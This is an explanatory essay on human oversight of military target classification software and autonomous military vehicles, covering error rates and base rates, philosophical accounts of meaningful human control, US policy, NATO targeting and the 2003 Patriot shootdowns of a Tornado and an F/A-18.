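# Automatic target classification and autonomous driving in the military: what human oversight they require

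## What the two systems do and what human oversight means

Military target classification software assigns an object detected by a sensor to a category, such as tank, truck or civilian car. Autonomous driving software steers and brakes a vehicle and finds its route without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Human oversight covers everything people do to direct, check, stop and answer for these systems before, during and after use.

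In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against treating "military AI" as a single category when asking how much oversight it needs. They sort military systems by what they do (processing intelligence, nominating targets, guiding a weapon over its last stretch, moving supplies) and hold that a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. So it helps to examine what target classification and autonomous driving each do before asking how a person should oversee them.

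### From sensor data to a label

The older engineering name for target classification is automatic target recognition (ATR). *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR, describes the usual two-stage design for a camera image. A detector scans the whole image and marks the spots that stand out from their background. A classifier then examines each spot, discards clutter (such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees) and can assign a category to what remains. Other data may help, such as the sensor's altitude, the range to the object or a terrain map. The output gives each object's position, its category and the estimated probability of that category. Radar recognition has the same two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines it as detection followed by classification for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image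 from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path.

How much a category is worth depends on how fine it is. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations*, set out four levels for the US Army. Detection means that something in view may be of military interest, so that the observer looks closer. Classification, in the narrow sense of this ladder, puts the object in a broad class: tracked vehicle, wheeled vehicle, human, other animal. Recognition picks a category within the class, such as tank rather than personnel carrier. Identification names the model, an M1A2 or a T-80. (In ordinary use, "target classification" covers everything above detection.)

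Under the Army's earlier definitions, from about 1992, identifying an object included establishing whose side it was on. Self and colleagues dropped that requirement, and the observer does not confirm allegiance at any of their levels, because an enemy and a NATO member may both own the same kind of tank, such as the T-72. The levels fit people even less well. An observer may tell a rifle from a rake, but Self and colleagues write that telling a combatant from a non-combatant takes several observations together, plus knowledge of the situation. They add that a decision to shoot must also account for the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when it may fire.

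### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The classifier labels an object by computing a score for how strongly it resembles a target. If the score is above a threshold, the software raises an alert. Four outcomes are possible. A true positive is a real target that triggers an alert, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless object that triggers one. A false negative, or miss, is a real target that triggers no alert, and a true negative is a harmless object that triggers none.

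The software scores some civilian trucks higher than some camouflaged tanks, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more tanks but also flags more civilian trucks, and raising it reduces both. A detection rate is meaningless without a false-alarm rate because, as the textbook chapter points out, software that reported a target at every pixel would detect 100% of targets. Engineers therefore plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and someone must choose a point on it. That choice is an early act of oversight because it sets how many missed enemies a force will accept in order to reduce false alerts on civilians.

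A third quantity matters as much as the two error rates: how common targets are in the first place. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 10 of them are military. The software catches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 9.5 correct alerts on average, and 5% of 990 gives another 49.5 that are wrong. Of about 59 alerts, then, about 16% are right. In general, if *p* is the share of targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

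*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table varies the threshold and the share of targets. All its rates are invented for illustration.

| Case (1,000 vehicles) | Targets caught | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military; catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 military; lower threshold: 99% and 15% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 148.5 | 6% |
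| 10 military; higher threshold: 80% and 1% | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 500 military; catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 475 | 25 | 25 | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same software with the same threshold. Its alerts are nearly always right on a front line where half of all vehicles are military, but mostly wrong on a road full of refugees. A unit that learned to trust the software on the front line would also trust it on the road.

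Cazares (2015) works through a similar case in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute. An imaginary cargo scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of which are bombs. It finds 90 of the bombs and raises 500 false alarms, so 15% of its alarms are correct. Its developers are pleased with the detection rate, but its operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch the machine off. Cazares proposes a second, more accurate check on the 590 items that set off the first. In her example, the two checks together leave 113 alarms, of which 78% are correct, but they miss 12 bombs, compared with 10 for the first scanner alone.

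A person who examines each alert can serve as a second check of this kind, but this helps only if the person catches the software's errors. An operator who approves everything leaves the 16% unchanged. This failure is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Checking alerts also does not reduce misses, because the checker never sees the vehicles that raised no alert.

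Real software can fall far short of 95%. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, which no public model had been trained on. The task was easier than targeting because tanks and civilian cars both counted as "vehicle". The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%, where 100% means finding every object with no false detections. On small objects filmed from the air, no model scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a poor match. The models also had no military training images, so the results measure off-the-shelf performance, which may be well below what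 an army could achieve with its own system. Liezenga and colleagues add that an operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

### How a military vehicle drives itself

Driving software repeats four steps many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the ground and the objects on it. Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects them as the vehicle drifts. The U.S. Army's *GVSC and West Point Advance Ground Vehicle Autonomy* describes officers building these pieces for a test vehicle. One officer used lidar to map the surroundings and plan paths to requested GPS points. Another connected a lane-detection and path-planning model to a feedback controller,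 which continually corrects the vehicle's course.

*Verti-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for driving on rough terrain, explains that every step is harder off the road. Shaking disturbs the motion sensors that help with localisation, and vegetation offers few fixed landmarks. For perception, the vehicle has to distinguish tall grass, which a truck can push through, from a rock of the same height. Planning and control must allow for wheels that slip and slopes that could roll the vehicle over, whereas a planner on a flat road mainly has to avoid collisions.

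Armies also automate driving to different degrees. In teleoperation, a person controls every movement from a distance over a data link. Breaking Defense's *The Army's Universal Robot Driver* (2019) reports that a satellite link lets operators in Detroit drive robots in Australia, but that drivers get less information from screens than they would inside the vehicle and react more slowly because of delay on the link. In leader-follower driving, one or more trucks trail a lead vehicle, which may have a person at the wheel. Waypoint navigation sends the vehicle between set points, but the term covers two different methods. Breaking Defense describes a person who sets a destination and perhaps some points on the way, and calls the result truly self-driving. GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* describes a truck that replays a path someone has programmed or driven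 beforehand. Under full autonomy, the vehicle finds its own route and handles whatever it meets, though a person usually still picks the destination. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *The Defence AI Playbook* (2024), wants a resupply vehicle that plots a safe route to a destination set by its operator, avoids obstacles and threats, and keeps operating safely if it loses communications.

Civilian engineers grade cars by how much of the driving the machine does, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), and the title of the 2021 edition still limits it to on-road motor vehicles. It does not account for mud, an enemy who jams the data link, or a commander who would rather lose a truck than stop it. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers' *Levels of Autonomy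 for Non-Road Equipment* (2025) sets out a separate scale, which suggests that makers of tractors and mining machines also found the road scale a poor fit. At one of its levels, the supervisor may be off the machine.

Military attempts at an autonomy scale go back at least to 2003, when a working group began to define levels with an Army programme as its first client. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the group's papers. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) proposed testing an unmanned ground vehicle's components alone, because existing methods could rate the vehicle only for a specific mission and environment. For oversight, a rating tied to a specific mission and environment seems safer, because a commander always sends a vehicle over particular ground, and a rating earned elsewhere may not hold there.

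### Checking that it works

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. A classifier can pass verification by finding 95% of vehicles in the specified set of summer photographs, but fail validation because the army needs it in snow and it doesn't work well enough there.

The gap comes from operating conditions, which are the terrain, weather, sensors, objects and enemy behaviour a system has to work with. According to the textbook chapter, a measured probability predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best model extra training on civilian drone footage, its score on images taken from the air rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. For driving, the Ministry of Defence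 names testing and assurance as the main difficulty, because hostile environments may differ greatly from training and normal use. A further problem is deciding how many images or miles a sound test requires.

### Who decides, who can stop it, who answers for it

Three phrases describe a person's role when a system acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. The phrases don't specify what the person knows or how much time they have to use that knowledge. Many writers therefore ask for "meaningful" human control, in which people have the information, time, skill and authority to determine what the system does and take responsibility for it.

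A person can also have judgment or control without the other. Judgment is a person's own assessment of whether an action is lawful and wise, while control includes the power to change or stop it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, 2025) summarises the US Defense Department's principles for AI, which put the two under separate headings. The "responsible" principle requires people to exercise appropriate judgment, and the "governable" principle requires that they can switch a system off. For example, an operator with a stop button but no picture of the target can stop an attack but cannot assess whether it is lawful or wise. An analyst might realise that the target is a school bus but have no way to redirect or stop the missile already in flight.

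Human oversight starts long before an attack. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes Australia's commitment to a legal review of every new weapon. It also describes national principles under which identifiable people are accountable for each phase of an AI system's life.

HENSOLDT, a sensor maker, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, describe a scenario in which an officer has to use judgment because a submarine's software cannot determine whether an approaching vessel is military. Their classifier scored a photograph of a whaling ship 28% "training ship", which they count as civilian, and 20% "patrol boat". A heat map showed that an object on the bow had raised the military score. The officer in the scenario zooms in, recognises a harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the way. The case is favourable because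 the designers chose the picture, the officer has time to look and, most importantly, the software warned that the classification was uncertain. If it had scored the whaler 90% military, no such warning would have prompted the officer to look again.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, sets three main duties for those who plan or decide on attacks. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, and treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

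A classification score is relevant to part of the first duty, distinction, and to the verification required by the third. It is not enough to establish distinction, because an object correctly labelled "tank" may be a wreck or have a crew that is trying to surrender. Judging proportionality requires facts that the label does not contain, such as who is in the house next to the tank and what destroying the tank would achieve.

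An unarmed supply truck that runs over a pedestrian has not attacked anyone, so these duties mostly do not apply to it. But a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations still applies, as do ordinary safety rules.

### Where driving and targeting meet

A target classification can become the basis for an attack, which is a deliberate act that someone has to justify. Deaths caused by autonomous driving, by contrast, are normally accidents. A person often, though not always, has time to approve a strike, but nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel. Oversight of a driverless truck therefore has to rely more on testing, limits on where it may go, and a reliable way to stop it.

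The two technologies still overlap, because a driving system also has to classify objects, for example to tell people from bushes. It uses a threshold to do this and can make both kinds of error. The vehicle may hit a person the system fails to detect. If the system mistakes a bush for a person, the vehicle stops needlessly, which is a nuisance on a test track but dangerous under fire. A force may therefore be tempted to set the threshold higher in combat, which puts pedestrians at greater risk.

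According to the textbook chapter, target recognition may one day serve as "the brains of a robotic platform". On an armed vehicle, the label "person" could then be a reason to brake or a reason to aim the gun. If the vehicle can also fire without further human intervention once someone has activated it, it is an autonomous weapon system, and approving its route does not replace judging its targets.

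## A philosophical test of control applied to weapons and to cars

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. As Nathan Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Moyes was urging the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and wanted a definition of such control over individual attacks to be central to any ban, but his group barely supplied one.

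States took up the phrase "meaningful human control" anyway. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes statements by Denmark, which said that all use of force must remain under such control, and Croatia, which was open to banning weapons that operate without it. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute found the phrase more precise than talk of a "loop", and liked that it raised the issue of the quality of control and implied that people are responsible for each attack. A government could accept all of that without saying what a person must know or do. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) reports that the parties had not even agreed whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, since states that wanted a ban and states that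 wanted to buy such weapons could both endorse it. The United States kept its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing definition of control. They begin with cases where control falls short. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Someone with real power over a machine may still misjudge what it can do, or be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. Naming someone as legally responsible doesn't solve this, because criminal courts usually also require knowledge and intention.

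Their theory comes from the debate on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to good reasons for acting otherwise, and if that process is their own. An agoraphobe who sees that a stranger outside needs help but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets both and is therefore responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" beyond the brain to include the machines through which a person acts, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

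They call the first condition tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The "system" includes the operators and their screens as well as the software. Since reasons depend on facts, the system must respond to facts too, which they explain using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer serving for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. He then wins this year's as well. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed the same if he had lost.

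Now let *P* be "there are children at the target" and let *M* be the method a commander uses to find out. *M* tracks *P* only if both of these hold:

- if there were no children, *M* would not report any;
- if there were children, *M* would report them.

Because of the word "would", a good test score is not enough to meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. For software that works with probabilities, they accept "reasonable" reliability but don't specify the threshold, which leaves a large part of the practical problem unresolved.

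The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check in advance that it will let him do his duty. If the system's designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead.

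The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Programmers might know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commander will answer for its use. The commander might accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. On this account, nobody would then have meaningful control, even though all of them mean well.

Control doesn't make a system good. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore guilty. This seems right about blame, but it makes it less clear which reasons count as "relevant" in the tracking condition. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* takes the stricter view that a system must track normative reasons, meaning those that really count for or against an act, not just its user's wishes. An engineer can test whether a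 weapon follows its user's wishes, but testing the stricter condition requires an agreed standard of right conduct, and the law of war supplies only part of one.

### A classifier and a supply truck

Suppose a classifier picks out tanks for an analyst to approve. To track the facts, it would have to change its label if a tractor replaced the tank in the same field and light. Tracking the commander's reasons is harder, because the label leaves out much of what she has to weigh, such as a crew's surrender. The classifier therefore fails the condition by itself. But the condition applies to the classifier and the analyst together, and they can meet it if the analyst has other information, the time to use it and the authority to refuse. If the analyst approves every proposal within seconds, the pair responds only to the classifier's score and fails the condition, even though a human made each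 final decision.

Tracing can fail less noticeably when a unit moves its software from the front line to a road full of refugees, where most alerts are wrong. The engineer who set the threshold understands why this happens but may not know that the unit has moved, while the commander knows about the move but may not know that it matters. They could solve this by talking to each other, so this failure is probably easier to fix than the classifier's inability to recognize a surrender.

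Different reasons are relevant for a driverless supply truck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should obey all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but may not need to follow the laws of armed conflict at all. They also point out that changing the road can improve control as much as changing the car. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. An army can fence off a supply road inside a base, but it cannot keep refugees off the route outside, so a truck that mistakes a crouching child for a bush there fails the tracking condition.

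In an ambush the commander may want the truck to keep moving, but a truck with a single fixed braking rule cannot adjust to that. A "combat" setting could allow it, but someone has to know how much the setting endangers pedestrians and accept responsibility for switching it on. The officer who releases the truck on a particular route is the natural candidate to meet the tracing condition, if that officer knows what the truck's sensors miss.

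Having a person in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee meaningful human control either. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) works out the tracking condition for "dual-mode" cars, such as a Tesla with Autopilot, which either a person or the software can drive, and compares it with the idea of control in engineering and traffic psychology. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic engineering theories stress the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking concerns the degree to which the machine's behaviour changes with the controller's reasons. A driver who has a hand on the wheel but has stopped watching the road still has the causal link, but the car may not be responding to any of the driver's reasons.

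Some of these reasons are close to the car's behaviour, such as the driver's wish to turn left now. Others are further away, like a setting that keeps the speed low and the gaps long, or a law on where such cars may drive. They can conflict, as when a driver in a hurry meets a speed limit, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would generally let society's rules prevail over one driver's own interpretation of them. A supply convoy has the same problem, with headquarters and the convoy commander in place of the legislator and the driver. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) applied the account to the closest civilian counterpart of such a convoy, a line of trucks that travel as a group.

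### Why defence and transport began from opposite worries

Governments had to write policy without waiting for a philosophical account of control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares US policy on weapons and on cars, using public documents from 2012 to 2018. People feared that machines would take over life-and-death decisions in defence, but hoped that they would bring benefits in transport by making the driver unnecessary. The Pentagon therefore asked for human judgment over the use of force in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, while the Department of Transportation announced that its vehicle rules would no longer assume a human driver. Some states still wanted cars to have a human driver.

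Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two types of control in both fields. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person while it operates, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance because of what designers, testers and lawyers did beforehand.

| | Autonomous weapons | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | An operator approves attacks, or can override the weapon | A driver takes over, or a safety driver watches during road tests |
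| Indirect control | Legal review, testing, training and procedures | Mostly voluntary safety standards and testing; choices about how software should act in unavoidable crashes |

The typology is useful because it replaces an argument about what "autonomy" means with a question about where people are involved. It also shows that an override guarantees little. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and they found no specific guidance on how an operator should use that veto. They also found it unclear how a car's software should prompt a person to take over.

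Their most awkward finding is that, under the directive's 2012 text, senior officials could cite "urgent military operational need" to waive both the testing requirements and the requirement for an override, which left the legal review as the only binding check. Military policy thus allowed most controls to be waived, even though the fear of losing control was initially greater for weapons than for cars. This is a serious gap for tracking, because without tests a commander has little evidence that the weapon will respond to the right facts.

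### Does control have to happen at the moment of attack?

Ekelhof, who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the weapon. NATO targeting is a six-phase cycle with political limits set before it starts. The alliance's council approves broad sets of targets, and the force commander turns political aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and rank individual targets, and others match a weapon or a non-lethal means to each one. Ekelhof reports that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90% of the work. Software that helps compile the target list may therefore have more influence on who dies than software that guides the missile. Human control is also not necessarily lost when a pilot deliberates little at the end, because others exercised it earlier.

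Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept nearly all of this, since they allow a person far from the attack to be in control. The difficulty for Ekelhof is tracing, because a longer chain makes it easier for knowledge of the software and responsibility for the strike to end up with different people. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency spread over many places and networked systems as a fundamental operational, ethical and legal challenge, and warns against treating it as a straightforward problem to solve. Ekelhof herself warns that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could cause an unacceptable loss of control. Her objection is best read as a good correction to where the two conditions apply.

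Wood goes further and claims that people can meaningfully control a weapon that nobody can watch or recall after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its user can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, limit its range and running time, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them, and argues that control belongs in the policy loop. He says that requiring a human decision on each attack would amount to a ban in disguise, and would also rule out missile defences that have been in service for decades. He assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapons do not keep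 learning in the field.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition as stated. He writes that he controls his office thermostat even though it cannot detect that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. If he forgets to turn it up, he has been careless with a device he controlled all along. The dispute is partly over the word "control", which Wood uses to mean control of the tool. He says that nobody fully controls outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the outcome itself to respond to the right reasons. They too allow people to achieve this by choosing the surroundings, so the weapon kept away from bulldozers resembles their car in its own lane.

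The remaining disagreement depends on time. Suppose that farmers flee on their tractors during the night of the attack. Wood compares such mishaps to throwing a grenade into a building that turns out to have civilians inside, a risk the thrower knowingly took. But a grenade takes seconds, and the facts have much longer to change while a weapon searches for an hour. Wood grants that precautions must increase with distance in space and time. It seems that control exercised beforehand can suffice where the facts are likely to hold until the weapon has finished, as in a missile attack on a ship far from other traffic, but is weak on a road where anyone may turn up. Such control also requires competent users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, on how much a general would have to weigh before each deployment, including the presence of civilians, the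 weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place and its resistance to hacking. They doubt that official procedures alone ensure that commanders can weigh all this.

Wood's argument is more surprising when applied to software that only recommends. He calls the anti-tank weapon "will-extending" because its user has to think the attack through before launch. A decision aid can be "will-offloading" because it proposes a target first and the human reacts, and over time may simply defer. An analyst who approves every strike could then have less control than an officer who launches a weapon and walks away. Wood calls this a difference in kind. That looks too strong, because someone also sets the decision aid's criteria in advance, and Wood admits that design and training can keep people thinking. Experiments would have to show whether they do. Still, his argument is a strong reason not to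 treat a human in the loop as sufficient oversight.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control", which they argue implies micro-managing fairly simple machines. Australian doctrine makes command the wider term, covering responsibility, authority, accountability, decisions and leadership, while control concerns carrying out orders. They also argue that armies don't work by micro-management. Under "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose, acceptable risk and desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want people to command capable machines in a similar way.

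The complaint is fair against the demand for control over every individual attack, but it does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who never asked for micro-management. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand what an order is for and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. To leave the "how" to a machine safely, a commander would need good evidence that the machine responds to the reasons behind the order, which is a more demanding form of the tracking condition.

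### Making control something to design and test

Engineers need a method as well as a definition, and *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes one from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The method requires people to make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy, though a machine may carry out a decision that a person made earlier. Designers analyse the technology, the setting and the moral risks, divide the tasks between people and machines, evaluate the result and repeat the process. The researchers tried parts of the method with military users on a search-and-rescue task for soldiers and robots.

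The method treats the timing of control as a design choice. Prior control leaves time to think, which real-time control may not, but it relies on older information. Van Diggelen and colleagues generally favour combining the two, with as many moral decisions as possible made early and the chance of a late correction. They warn against giving a person an impossible task, as when an automated car suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic and the driver is then blamed for a bad design.

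Their rule is hard to apply in borderline cases. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that waits for a certain ship's sound leaves a little more room for error, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves much more. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that no clear boundary separates these cases and leave the distinction to expert judgment. They also give locomotion as an example of a task without moral weight. That may be true for a robot in an empty field, but it is doubtful for a supply truck driving through a village.

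The two Delft conditions suggest more direct tests. For tracking, an evaluator can change only one morally relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. For example, the evaluator could replace the tank with a bulldozer, or keep the same picture and add an order that forbids strikes near a school. The test should include the analyst, since the condition covers the whole system. For tracing, an evaluator can ask the commander to predict where the system will fail and compare the answer with the test results. A commander whose predictions are badly wrong doesn't yet meet the condition, even if written orders assign them responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for similar evidence on drivers, using psychological data on whether people are able and motivated to take over when a car prompts them to. They also call for training and licensing to close any gap.

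## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both cases, the soldiers believed they were firing at an enemy missile, and someone had the power to stop the attack.

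### How a battery classified a track

A battery's radar records the position and movement of each object it detects as a track. Software compares the track with stored criteria and assigns it a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions). The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features Patriot uses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds the object's location, electronic emissions and response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal.

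In IFF, the battery transmits a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and an encrypted code, Mode 4, could work alongside it. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that an object is hostile, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with failed equipment replies.

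The crew could also choose how much of the firing decision to leave to the software. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets the set criteria unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Safeguard was meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risk of a wrong shot seemed worth taking. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and mistakes are more likely. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its software was too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning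 it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but he thinks the Army was too pleased with the system after the war to worry about them. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

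### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

An RAF board of inquiry investigated the first shootdown, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. As it began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the pilot and navigator died instantly.

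Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the shot. This is consistent with the board's account, in which the crew decided to fire and then launched a missile.

The Patriot crew had very little information beyond the symbol on their screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into their IFF equipment. Mode 4 was working at the battery but not on the Tornado, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before take-off. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but aircrew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

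The board named eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised against generic threats and had done little work on spotting false alarms. The people who wrote the aircraft's return routes had not considered where the batteries were.

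The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Holding fire could therefore have prevented the deaths, but the crew had no way of knowing that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

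### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but required their launchers to be on standby, so that nothing would fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot, but this arrangement failed ten days later.

Accounts of the failure differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a battery near Karbala mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a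 missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's version, radar interference had created a false missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

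Hawley's account explains more, since Central Command did not explain in its summary why operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. He also led the Army's later work on Patriot operators' vigilance. Still, his is one expert's account, published nearly fourteen years after the event. Neither he nor the Post gives a figure for how long the director had.

In both versions, the soldiers treated agreement as confirmation. If two batteries each wrongly report a missile once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases. But if the same interference or classification criteria cause the errors in both, they will be wrong together once in 100 cases, and the second report adds nothing. A command centre therefore needs to know whether the batteries' errors are independent before it relies on a second report.

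An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army taught them. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found breaches of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

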